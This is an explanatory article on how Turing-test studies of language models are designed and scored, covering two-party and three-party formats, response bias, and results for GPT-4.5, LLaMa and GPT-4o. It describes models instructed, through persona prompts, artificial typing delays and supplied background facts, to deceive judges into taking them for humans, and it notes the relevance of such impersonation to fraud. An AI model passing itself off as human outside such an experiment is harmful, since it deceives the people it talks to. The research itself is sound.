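# Imitation games as evaluations of language models: how Turing-test studies are run and what a pass shows

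## What is an imitation game, and why use one to evaluate a language model?

An imitation game is a text conversation in which a person tries to tell a human from a machine that is imitating one. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950, and most people know it as the Turing test. For decades it was mainly a thought experiment in philosophy, with an occasional public contest. Since 2023 researchers have run it as a controlled experiment on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of those models passed in studies from 2025 and 2026.

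The judge, whom many papers call the "interrogator", asks the questions and gives the verdict. A witness is a hidden human or machine that tries to come across as human. In a two-party game, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine. In a three-party game, the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and says which one is human.

### One game, from the judge's chair

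The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a three-party game online for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. A participant waits in a lobby until the software finds a second participant, then learns that they will be the judge in this round. The screen looks like a messaging app with two chat panels, one for Witness A and one for Witness B, and a timer runs at the top. The judge knows that one witness is the second participant and the other is a program.

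The judge writes first in each panel and may bring up anything. Each player can send only one message at a time, of at most 300 characters, and neither witness can see the other's chat. The program's replies are delayed because instant answers would reveal that it is a program. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the preprint of the same study, gives the delay as one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character of the reply (for typing), about 0.03 seconds per character of the previous message (for reading), and a random pause for thinking. A 40-character reply therefore takes about 13 seconds, plus reading and thinking time.

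The chat closes after five minutes, or sooner if the judge ends it. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, so judges had little evidence to use. After the chat, the judge fills in a form, choosing which witness was human, setting a slider that runs from complete confidence in A through "total guess" to complete confidence in B, and typing a reason. Nobody tells the judge whether the choice was right before the next round begins. Each participant plays eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness.

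In one game that Jones and Bergen reproduce, Witness A was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, and Witness B was a human. The judge decided with 87% confidence that A was the human, and explained, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes."

### What Turing proposed

The original imitation game, described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), was for three people: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator in a separate room. The interrogator knows the other two only as X and Y and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. They type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. If asked about the length of his hair, the man might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are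 about nine inches.

Turing then let a machine take the man's part and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. This question replaced "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to deserve discussion. Some readers have concluded that the machine is supposed to pass for a woman. Jack Copeland, who introduced Turing's paper in a 2004 edition, finds that unlikely, since a man takes the part of B later in the same paper. On Copeland's reading, the man-imitates-woman game measures how often an interrogator goes wrong when both players are people, and the machine has to match that rate. Most modern experiments leave this game out and compare the judge's accuracy with chance.

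Typing hid the players' voices, and it also drew what Turing called a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, so a machine's lack of skin would not count against it. His sample questions show that he meant the conversation to range widely. When the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. It gives a correct checkmate in a chess problem after 15 seconds. It takes about half a minute to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. To win, a machine has to be as slow and as fallible as a person, so the game rewards resemblance to a human even on questions where that means a worse answer.

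### The criterion and the prediction

Later in the paper, Turing made a forecast that people have confused with the test ever since. He believed that in about fifty years programmers would get computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This was a guess about what engineers could build by around 2000. The test's criterion is the question he posed earlier in the paper, whether the interrogator goes wrong as often when the machine plays as when the man does.

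The two are far apart. A program can satisfy the forecast even if judges correctly identify it in seven games out of ten, picking the human more than twice as often as the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and conversation length as adjustable parameters, which Turing fixed only for his forecast. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, adds that Turing never set a duration for the game or even required one. Researchers have nonetheless made five minutes the convention, and Jones and Bergen write that Turing suggests this length for the test.

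In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Proudfoot recounts the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. This estimate sounds much less optimistic than his 1950 forecast but need not contradict it, since misleading three judges in ten for five minutes is a much easier task.

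He also changed the game for the radio audience. In the published discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a jury replaces the lone interrogator. The jury questions one hidden party at a time, sometimes a man instead of a machine, and judges "quite a number of times". The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing gave no figure. Proudfoot reports in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that he warned that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. Today's two-party game follows this version, and the three-party game follows the 1950 version.

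### ELIZA and the contests

The first well-known program to raise the question in practice was ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It used hand-written rules to pick out words in the user's message and turn them into a reply, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. People still credited it with understanding. The tendency to do this with simple conversational programs is called the ELIZA effect. It has been a standing objection to imitation games because it suggests that a machine can win when the judge is generous. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?* that Weizenbaum himself objected when people treated ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's test.

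Public contests came later and settled little. The Loebner Prize, which ran annually from 1991 to 2019, gave a bronze medal and several thousand dollars to the best chatbot entered. It also offered $25,000 and $100,000 for chatbots that passed versions of the test, but *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports that no program ever won those larger prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes entrants that judges could identify as machines with quite unsubtle questions. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges at an event in memory of Turing, and news spread that a machine had passed. OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* still describes the result as a pass. But as Temtsin and colleagues point out, 33% counts as a pass only if Turing's forecast is treated as the criterion.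 They also suspect that judges made considerable allowances for a chatbot posing as a foreign child, though Turing had expressly allowed machines such tricks. PC Therapist had already fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot more than half in 2011. All three trials were too small to show how often an average judge would be fooled.

### The language model as witness

Unlike ELIZA, which followed a script, a language model has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Further training on feedback has shaped those continuations into helpful conversation. Researchers steer the model with a system prompt, written instructions that it receives before the conversation and that the judge never sees. The model generates each message from the prompt and the conversation so far.

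The model needs a prompt like this because, as Jones and Bergen observe, it would otherwise fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI. In their shortest version, they tell the model that it is about to take part in a Turing test and must convince the interrogator that it is human. They also give it the rules, a description of the chat window and news from after its training data ended. Some of this material is common ground, meaning knowledge that the judge and the human witness share but a machine may lack. It included the current psychology class schedule for games among students and the fee for games among paid online workers. The software adds a name, a home city and the local time. A prompt with only this information is called a no-persona prompt. A persona prompt also gives the model a character and a writing style to adopt. With either prompt, the study evaluates the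 model together with its instructions.

These experiments still include ELIZA as a manipulation check, a condition with a known outcome. If judges do no better than chance against a new model, the model may be convincing, or the judges may have been bored and clicked at random. If the same judges reliably pick the human over ELIZA, boredom is no longer a good explanation, although the check shows only that they can detect a crude difference. Individual judges can still be wrong about ELIZA. One judge in Jones and Bergen's preprint chose ELIZA as the human with 87% confidence and explained, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile", presumably referring to the real human.

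### A live opponent instead of an answer key

Developers mostly evaluate language models with static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answer keys. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right. Proudfoot's example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is the General Language Understanding Evaluation, in which every system does the same language tasks, typically to compare one machine with another.

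An imitation game has no answer key. A reply of 105621 may serve the machine better than 105721, and a refusal to write a sonnet may serve it better than a good sonnet. The evaluation is outcome-based: it records what happens to a live opponent, who at the end either holds a false belief about which witness was human or does not. For a three-party game the arithmetic is short:

- Win rate = games in which the judge picks the machine ÷ all games.
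- Judge accuracy = 100% − win rate.

If judges pick the machine as the human in 40 games out of 100, the win rate is 40% and judge accuracy is 60%. Judges who guess at random produce a win rate of 50%, the chance level.

One reason to use an imitation game is that a model can answer fixed questions correctly without the reasoning they were meant to test. It may have seen the questions, or similar ones, in its training text, or it may have learned shortcuts that produce right answers. Jones and Bergen describe the imitation game, by contrast, as flexible, interactive and adversarial. The judge can raise any subject that fits into text, so there is no list of questions for a model to memorise. The judge can also follow up an evasive or oddly polished reply with another question on the same point. Because the judge is trying to catch the machine out, they will press on any weakness they notice.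 These advantages depend on judges using the freedom they have. A judge who spends the five minutes on pleasantries gives the model an easy test, so the difficulty can vary from one judge to the next.

The game also measures whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing, which benchmarks mostly don't test. This matters in practice for fraud and for jobs that consist of short conversations, whether or not the system can think.

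A drawback of imitation games is that every result depends on two people as well as on the machine. When a judge picks the machine as the human, the machine may have been convincing, but the judge may also have been careless, or the human witness may have been curt, distracted or strange. The machine only has to seem more human than that one witness did in those few minutes. Researchers can average over such accidents by playing many games, but this takes a lot of people's time. Jones and Bergen needed 284 participants for the 1,023 games in their five-minute studies. Each game involved two people and the median length was 4.2 minutes, so the games took roughly 140 hours of participants' time in total. A laboratory can rerun a static benchmark on a new model without recruiting anyone.

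Judges also compare what they read with their own idea of how humans and machines write, and that idea changes as they spend more time with chatbots. The same model with the same prompt could therefore win more or less often in a study run a few years later.

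## What changes when the judge compares two partners instead of judging one?

The first large experiments with language models used the two-party game, mainly because it is easier to organise. A judge can start as soon as a program is available, whereas a three-party game always needs a second person online at the same time. People tend to compare the percentage from either format with 50%, which works for a three-party game but can make a machine in a two-party game look more or less human than it is.

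### The two-party studies

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online guessing game by AI21 Labs that drew more than 1.5 million players in its first month. Each chat lasted two minutes. Players had 20 seconds to write each message and could use at most 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five messages. At the end, each player guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4, and each had a persona. One was a production worker from Rio de Janeiro who never used capital letters. Another claimed to be the player's future self, who had come to warn them of a great danger.

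Players guessed right in 68% of games overall and in 73% when the partner was a person. When the partner was a bot, they guessed right in 60% of games and took the bot for a person in the other 40% of those games. Some people pretended to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages. To avoid rewarding this kind of acting, the designers had not told players what their partner guessed.

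In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) also objected that two minutes left little time for hard questions, especially when players had to prove their own humanity too, and that the game lacked a manipulation check. In their own public study, they gave each person one role, allowed five minutes and included ELIZA. They recruited unpaid players through social media and tried 45 combinations of model, prompt and randomness setting. The software gave more games to the combinations that were doing well.

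After exclusions, Jones and Bergen had 4,730 games. With the best GPT-4 prompt, codenamed Dragon, judges decided the model was human in 49.7% of 855 games. They said the same of real people in 66% of 793 games and of ELIZA in 22% of 171. Other GPT-4 prompts did much worse, and one succeeded in only 6% of its games. Jones and Bergen called the study exploratory because they had tried many prompts and reported which one did best.

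Jones and Bergen (2024) followed it with a confirmatory experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 500 paid participants, who each played a single round. One group served as the human witnesses. The other four groups were judges, each facing one kind of witness: a human, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Both GPT models used a lightly edited version of the Dragon prompt. In about 100 games for each kind of witness, judges called 67% of the humans human, 54% of the GPT-4 witnesses, 50% of the GPT-3.5 witnesses and 22% of the ELIZAs.

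Jones and Bergen's 2026 paper on the three-party game gives a higher figure, 77%, for OpenAI's later model GPT-4o. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) first reported it in an expanded version of the 2024 study, published under the same title. They repeated the experiment with undergraduates and gave GPT-4o the same prompt. Judges called GPT-4o human in 77% of games and real people human in 71%. Both the model and the group of judges changed between the 54% and 77% results, so the two figures alone can't show how much each change contributed to the rise.

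### Why 50% is not parity

Judges in these studies called about two-thirds of the real people human, so a machine indistinguishable from a person would also score about two-thirds. The 50% line is the score a machine would get on average from a judge who tossed a coin.

At the 2024 rates, judges would call 67 of 100 humans, 54 of 100 GPT-4s and 22 of 100 ELIZAs human. GPT-4's rate is above 50% but 13 points below the human rate, a gap that Jones and Bergen found too large to attribute to chance. If judges met the 100 humans and 100 GPT-4s in random order, they would be right about 67 humans and 46 GPT-4s. That is 113 correct verdicts out of 200, or 56.5%, which is slightly better than guessing, contrary to the study's title. With ELIZA in place of GPT-4, they would be right 145 times out of 200, or 72.5%.

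Now suppose the same judges were more suspicious and changed every fourth "human" verdict to "machine". The humans' score would drop from 67% to about 50%, GPT-4's from 54% to about 40% and ELIZA's from 22% to about 16%. GPT-4 would no longer pass the 50% line, even though its messages were the same. If the judges were instead more trusting and changed every fourth "machine" verdict to "human", the humans would rise to about 75%, GPT-4 to about 65% and ELIZA to about 41%. A lean towards one answer, which psychologists call response bias, moves every witness's score. One witness's score is therefore weak evidence of how well judges can tell people from machines.

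In their 2023 study, Jones and Bergen noticed that judges were generally biased towards "AI" verdicts. They suggested that judges may have assumed few people were online, or may have hated the idea of being fooled. Turing had worried in 1952 about jurors who would hate being fooled.

Judges had good reason to assume that their partner was a machine. Machines were the witnesses in 83% of the games that Jones and Bergen analysed. When only one person was on the site, the software matched that person with one machine after another, and players told the researchers that they had come to expect a machine. Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 games in which the judge's last three partners had all been machines, nearly a third of the games they had collected, but they think that some of the bias remained.

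The problem is the base rate, the share of witnesses who are human, which was about one in four in the 2024 experiment. The judges knew only that they would meet a human or an AI, and they each played once, so they couldn't learn the mix. They called 48% of all witnesses human, roughly what one would expect if they thought the odds were even. They were right about 60% of the time overall, while a judge who always answered "AI" would have been right 75% of the time.

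The base rate of bots in "Human or Not?" is harder to determine. Jannai and colleagues write that players knew they would face an AI at least half the time. But players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, 73% of games with human partners and 60% of games with bots, which implies that bots were the partners in only about 38% of games. A different mix would have changed the 68% figure, even with the same players and bots.

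One remedy is to score the machine and the human witnesses together. Jones and Bergen used a standard measure from psychology, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), to check whether some groups of judges were better than others:

d′ = Z(share of machines called machines) − Z(share of humans called machines)

Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that judges say "machine" equally often to machines and to people, however often that is. If suspicion simply moves the point at which a judge says "machine", it shifts both terms by the same amount and cancels out. Applying the formula to the overall rates gives this:

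| Machine | Machine called human | Real people called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, 2024 | 22% | 67% | 1.21 |
| AI21 Labs' bots, 2023 | 40% | 73% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 with its best prompt, 2023 | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 77% | 71% | −0.19 |

The two GPT-4 results are on opposite sides of 50% but close together on this scale. GPT-4o is the only machine in the table that judges called human more often than they called real people human. The studies differed in players, time limits and rules, so small differences in d′ between them mean little.

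### What a second witness adds

In a three-party game, every judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. This rule deals with response bias because even a very suspicious or trusting judge can't give both witnesses the same verdict.

Jones and Bergen give two further reasons for the three-party format in their 2026 paper. First, the judge can compare the machine with a real person answering at the same time in the next panel, rather than with a mental picture of how people write. Second, the result supports a different conclusion. Success in two-party games shows that a machine is easy to mistake for a human, while a machine that wins half of its three-party games is, in their view, indistinguishable from one, because judges couldn't pick out the real person even when comparing the two directly.

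A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of score relate. It assumes that the judge decides separately whether each witness seems human, answering yes at the rates found in the 2024 study. The judge then picks the one who seems human, or tosses a coin if both do or neither does.

- GPT-4 seems human and the person doesn't in 0.54 × 0.33, or about 18% of games. GPT-4 wins all of these.
- Both seem human in 0.54 × 0.67, or about 36% of games, and neither does in 0.46 × 0.33, or about 15%. GPT-4 wins half of these, which adds roughly another 26%.

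The total is a win rate of 43.5%. The sum simplifies to a short formula:

Win rate = 50% + (machine's two-party rate − humans' two-party rate) ÷ 2

Under this model, the machine wins 50% of its games exactly when judges would call it human as often as they call real people human. A 50% score in a two-party game does not indicate this parity. The formula gives ELIZA a win rate of 27.5%, while in the three-party studies of 2026 it won 23% of its games. Judges may have done a little better than the model because they can also choose the more convincing witness when both seem human. But ELIZA played only 133 games in those studies, with different judges, so the difference could easily be chance.

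### Is the three-party game always harder for the machine?

Jones and Bergen say the three-party game is likely to be the harder test. They point to earlier three-party studies in which judges spotted older language models more than 90% of the time. Judges spotted GPT-4 far less often in the two-party game, where they took it for a human 54% of the time. But the earlier studies used different prompts and rules, so the format may not explain the difference.

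GPT-4o's scores in two-party and three-party games also can't be compared directly, because its prompt differed. Judges called it human in 77% of two-party games, where it had a persona prompt, and it won only 21% of three-party games, where it had none. The nearest thing to a fair comparison is ELIZA, which has no prompt to vary. It scored 22% in the two-party study and 23% in the three-party one, so the second witness made no visible difference, at least for ELIZA.

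The formula suggests why. A machine that judges often take for human scores lower against a human rival, because the rival is often convincing too. A weak machine loses less, and can even gain, because the rival sometimes makes a bad impression. At the 2024 human rate of 67%, a machine scores lower in the three-party game if its two-party rate is above 33%, and slightly higher if its rate is below that.

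Reaching 50% is harder in the three-party game as long as judges would call most real people human, because the machine then has to match a rate above 50%. Judges have called most people human in all the studies so far. But if judges were so wary of chatbots that they called only 40% of real people human, a machine they called human 42% of the time would fail the 50% line in a two-party game and win 51% of its three-party games. The three-party game could therefore become the easier one to pass as people grow more used to good chatbots and more suspicious of everyone.

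The machine also benefits when an individual human witness is unconvincing. In 2024 Jones and Bergen gave this as a reason to prefer the two-party game, which removes what they called the confound of the third player's humanlikeness. In their 2023 study, some human witnesses pretended to be an AI for fun. Such a witness gives the machine a win in a three-party game, but lowers only the humans' score in a two-party game. If a machine wins 40% of its three-party games against sincere witnesses, and one witness in ten imitates an AI so well that the judge always rejects them, the machine's overall win rate rises to 46% with no change in its own performance.

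Most unconvincing witnesses aren't joking. Jones and Bergen argue that people vary in how human they seem, so if two real people competed as witnesses, judges might consistently prefer one of them. A machine then has to seem more human than half of the people it meets. This seems right as an account of what the win rate measures, and it means that the rate depends on who the witnesses are. The same machine would get different results against bored students than against people with a bonus at stake, which is a good reason to report who the witnesses were and what they stood to gain.

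### When everyone judges and everyone is judged

Another way to change the comparison is to drop the fixed roles. "Human or Not?" did this with pairs of players, who both guessed at the end. Later designs use larger groups.

The Turing Game brings together two people and one chatbot. Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues present it in *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Each person has one human partner and one machine partner, so a random guess is as likely to be right as in an ordinary three-party game. But because both people judge, one game can yield two verdicts. Neither person can concentrate on asking questions, because the other is trying to work out whether they are human. Jones and Bergen had seen the same drawback in "Human or Not?", and it remains when there are more players.

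In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) asked the machines to judge as well. A program randomly assigned 17 people and 19 language-model agents to "rooms" of four, where they appeared only as A, B, C and D and chatted as a group for three minutes. Everyone then named the participants they thought were human. The judges had several partners to compare but, unlike judges who know that exactly one of two partners is human, they did not know how many humans were in the room.

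Human judges were 72.1% accurate and AI judges 46.9%. How good 72.1% is depends on the scoring, which the paper describes in two ways. In one passage, Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. With three partners there are eight possible answers, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and 72.1% would be impressive. Elsewhere they describe the measure as accuracy in labelling participants as AI or human, where guessing would be right half the time.

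Their other figures fit the second description better. Human judges identified 65.8% of the humans, and half of the participants they labelled human were machines. If all these figures come from the same set of labels, about 28 of every 100 partners were human. The judges found 18 of those 28, missed 10, and mistook 18 machines for people, so 72 of their labels were right and 28 were wrong. On this reading, the judges had some ability to tell humans from machines, because half of the partners they labelled human were human, compared with 28% of all partners. But they were no more accurate than a judge who labelled every partner a machine, who would also have made 28 mistakes, one for each human.

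The AI judges made the opposite error, tending to call everyone human. Both groups judged fairly small open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. These models sent about 3.5 times as many messages as the people did, and their messages were more than three times as long. The human judges' accuracy ranged from 64% against one of these models to 74% against the largest. Thirteen of the 17 people worked or studied in computing, so they were not typical judges.

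## How did GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 fare against real people in five-minute games?

Jones and Bergen ran the five-minute three-party game with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, who received course credit, and separately with 158 people on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Jones and Bergen posted the results as a preprint in March 2025 and published them in the journal PNAS in May 2026, together with a later experiment that used fifteen-minute games.

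GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games when given a persona prompt, so judges picked it as the human nearly three times as often as they picked the real person. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, won 56% with the same prompt.

### Two groups, one procedure

Jones and Bergen chose these two models and the persona prompt after this combination did best in an exploratory study of seven models and five prompts. They then registered their hypotheses and tested the choice in new games. This removes a weakness of their 2023 study, because luck in the exploratory games can't raise the win rates in the new ones. But they still picked the models and prompt for being good at this, so a typical model with a typical prompt would probably do worse.

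Jones and Bergen's central hypothesis was that judges would not be able to tell the persona models from people. They also tested a stronger hypothesis, that judges would pick these models as the human more often than they picked the real people. They ran the experiment with students first, analysed those games, and then repeated it on Prolific, changing only some background facts in the prompts.

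There were six machine witnesses, in four groups:

- Control: ELIZA, or GPT-4o with a no-persona prompt.
- No persona: GPT-4.5 or LLaMa, each with a no-persona prompt.
- LLaMa with the persona prompt.
- GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt.

Over four rounds as judge, each participant met one machine from each group. Everyone who finished had faced both persona models, so a difference between those two can't be due to one having more perceptive judges. Only about half of the judges met ELIZA, so the manipulation check can be used to test attention among the students and the Prolific workers as groups, but not to identify individual judges who weren't paying attention.

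If everyone had judged four games, there would have been 1,136. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 after exclusions, 447 from students and 576 from Prolific. (Their text gives 445 for the students, but their results table adds up to 447, which fits the total.) The median game's eight messages seem to come from one of its two chats, because Jones and Bergen describe 22 messages per chat in the fifteen-minute games as nearly three times as many. If so, a typical judge sent each witness about four messages and read about four replies.

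### Hiding the machine's speed and ignorance

Written as a formula, the delay that Jones and Bergen use to hide the model's speed is:

Delay in seconds = 1 + 0.3 × characters in the reply + 0.03 × characters in the previous message + a random pause

The typing delay of 0.3 seconds per character equals 200 characters a minute, or about 40 words at five characters per word. Reading is ten times as fast. Both rates are averages, so two replies of the same length don't take exactly the same time. The software draws the random pause from a gamma distribution, so pauses are always positive, mostly fairly short and occasionally much longer. Jones and Bergen don't say which of two common conventions they used for the distribution's parameters, and the average pause is 16 times as long under one as under the other.

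Suppose the judge sends a 50-character question and the model answers in 80 characters. The delay is 1 second, plus 24 seconds for typing and 1.5 seconds for reading, for a total of 26.5 seconds before the random pause is added. A 300-character reply, the longest allowed, would take more than a minute and a half, nearly a third of the game. A model whose replies are as long as an ordinary chatbot's can therefore send only a few messages per game.

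The model's training text ends months before the game, and it has no location or clock, so gaps in its knowledge could also reveal that it isn't human. To prevent this, its prompt includes background facts such as recent news, the local time and a city that the software draws for each game.

A human witness knows all of this without being told. Giving it to the model seems fair if the aim is to test whether the model can converse like a person, and someone who wanted to use a model to impersonate people could supply the same facts and delays. But the experiment then doesn't test whether a model could work out for itself what it needs to know or how fast to answer.

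### The results

| Machine witness | Students: won–lost | Students: win rate | Prolific: won–lost | Prolific: win rate | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74–33 | 69.2% | 111–36 | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| LLaMa, persona | 49–59 | 45.4% | 90–49 | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| LLaMa, no persona | 14–39 | 26.4% | 33–37 | 47.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18–47 | 27.7% | 32–44 | 42.1% | 35.5% |
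| ELIZA | 11–49 | 18.3% | 20–53 | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9–45 | 16.7% | 18–53 | 25.4% | 21.6% |

The last column pools the games of both groups. Jones and Bergen give GPT-4o's pooled rate as 21%, though their counts come to 21.6%.

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt beat its human opponents comfortably in both groups. LLaMa's pooled rate of 56% is less informative because it averages two quite different results. Students picked LLaMa as the human slightly less often than they picked their fellow students, while Prolific workers picked it in nearly two games out of three. Without a persona, both models lost most of their games in each group, including nearly three out of four among students.

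Each win rate for a single group is based on 53 to 147 games, so chance alone could put it off by roughly 7 to 12 points in either direction. The table therefore can't show which of the two models is better without a persona, or whether GPT-4o is any worse than ELIZA.

Judges picked the real person in 53% of all 1,023 games, but their accuracy varied widely by system. They were right in 78% of games against ELIZA and GPT-4o, and in 27% against GPT-4.5 with a persona. Guessing would have given about 50% in both cases, so judges must have been responding to something in the conversations, and with GPT-4.5 it usually led them to pick the model as the human.

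### A game that GPT-4.5 won without a persona

In one of the Prolific games that Jones and Bergen reproduce in their preprint, Witness A was another Prolific worker and Witness B was GPT-4.5 with the no-persona prompt. The judge picked B as the human with 80% confidence, writing that it had been hard to guess this time but that "something about the way Witness B answered my questions" felt like a genuine person.

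This game is one of GPT-4.5's 32 wins in that condition, and judges picked the human in the other 44. The judge in this game could not know whether the round was harder than the earlier ones, because nobody had told them how those turned out. The judge's reason is also too vague to show what the model did well.

One student judge was 85% confident that LLaMa, playing without a persona, was human, because it gave "specific answers instead of more vague answers". The human witness's vagueness helped the model win, and a more forthcoming witness might have beaten the same replies.

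The preprint shows four example games, and the judge was wrong in all four. Judges were right slightly more than half the time overall, so the examples make them look less accurate than they were.

### Why did students do better?

Students picked the real person in 61% of their games, and Prolific workers did so in 47%. All six machines won less often with students than with Prolific workers. The gap was 6 points for GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, which could easily be chance, and 19 points for LLaMa with the same prompt, which is too large to be chance.

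Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground, for example by checking whether a witness knew the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. UC San Diego's own account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, gives the same explanation. This is plausible because a prompt can list this term's psychology courses but can't include everything a student picks up by living on a campus. Common ground wasn't enough against GPT-4.5 with a persona, which students still picked as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

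Campus knowledge may not be the main reason for the gap between students and the other judges. Jones and Bergen compared the two groups on each kind of question that judges asked, and students were more accurate on all but one. If campus knowledge explained the gap, we would expect the students' advantage to come mostly from questions that drew on it. Students may have been better judges or tried harder.

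The students may also have been better witnesses. Student judges always compared the machine with another student, and Prolific judges with another Prolific worker. If Prolific workers gave shorter or duller answers, the machines would have won more often on Prolific even against equally good judges. The two experiments can't separate these explanations because judges and witnesses changed together. Having each group judge games with witnesses from the other would help separate them. The groups also differed in age, averaging 21 among the students and 39 on Prolific.

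### The exit survey

After their last round, participants gave their age, gender and education, and said how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. They also rated AI's intelligence, said how they felt about it and estimated how often they had been right. Jones and Bergen then looked for factors that correlated with participants' accuracy as judges.

No factor predicted judges' accuracy in both groups. Students who thought they had done well had done better, but this wasn't true on Prolific. On Prolific, accuracy varied with gender, the number of games a judge had completed and how intelligent the judge thought AI was, none of which mattered among students. Knowing more about language models or using chatbots more often made no detectable difference in either group.

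Jones and Bergen treat this part of the analysis as exploratory. They tested whether accuracy was related to nine characteristics in each of two groups, for a total of 18 comparisons. Even if no effects were real, about one comparison would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Four did, so some of the effects may be real, but each needs another study to confirm it.

The absence of an effect is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Each judge gave at most four verdicts, each against a different machine, so an individual's score is a very rough measure of skill. Most of the students were within two years of 21, so their experiment had almost no chance of finding an effect of age, and an effect found only among Prolific participants would have counted as inconsistent. The survey makes it unlikely that experience with chatbots gives people a large advantage in this game, but it can't rule out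 a modest one.

### GPT-4o and other gaps in the design

GPT-4o took part only with the no-persona prompt, as a baseline. The gap between its 21% win rate and GPT-4.5's 73% with a persona therefore reflects differences in both model and prompt. The only direct comparison of the two models in these experiments is without a persona, where GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and GPT-4o won 21%.

With a persona, GPT-4o had outscored real people by 77% to 71% in the two-party game. The formula relating the two formats converts those rates to a three-party win rate of about 53%. This is a rough estimate from a simple model, but it suggests that GPT-4o might have come close to its human opponents if Jones and Bergen had given it a persona, as they did GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1.

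Jones and Bergen also ran no games between two people, so their results don't show how unusual a 73% win rate would be for a person. A particularly engaging student might beat other students about as often as GPT-4.5 did. They leave other changes to later work, including expert judges, rewards for correct verdicts and practice with feedback.

### Judging from transcripts

*Judging the Judges*, which Rathi, Bergen and Jones presented at a cognitive science conference in 2025, reported a separate experiment that reused transcripts from the two-party games in which GPT-4o had scored 77%. Of the 616 games, 395 were with machines and 221 with people. Fifty participants from the same population as the original judges each read 50 transcripts and said whether the witness was a human or an AI, which gave 2,500 verdicts.

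The readers called real people human 73% of the time and ELIZA human 12% of the time. GPT-4o's rate was 84% when its prompt told it to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes, 64% with a sarcastic, moody persona, and 30% with no persona. This range, from far below the human rate to above it, is another reason not to treat GPT-4o's 21% in the three-party games as the limit of what it can do.

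Rathi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether judges do better when they ask the questions themselves. The original judges were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Readers couldn't follow up on a suspicious answer or see how long each reply had taken, yet they did nearly as well. This suggests that judges gained little from seeing the timing of replies, and less than one might expect from asking their own questions. Rathi and colleagues suggest that judges may not know which questions would expose a machine, or that the models may be good enough that ordinary questions don't expose them.

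They also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked it for verdicts. It was right only 49% of the time, and Rathi and colleagues conclude that it is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. But it called 81% of all witnesses human, although nearly two-thirds of them were machines, so much of its poor score comes from response bias. Applying the d′ formula to the overall rates separates the two:

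| Judge | Accuracy | Machines called machines | Humans called machines | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who asked the questions | 64% | 60% | 29% | 0.81 |
| People who read the transcripts | 60% | 53% | 27% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o reading the transcripts | 49% | 25% | 8% | 0.73 |

By this measure, GPT-4o separated humans from machines about as well as the human readers did, but it needed much more evidence to label something a machine. These rates combine ELIZA with every version of GPT-4o, so they don't show how well any judge did against the best persona. GPT-4o did worse than the human judges against that persona, labeling it human 95% of the time.

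## What result counts as a pass?

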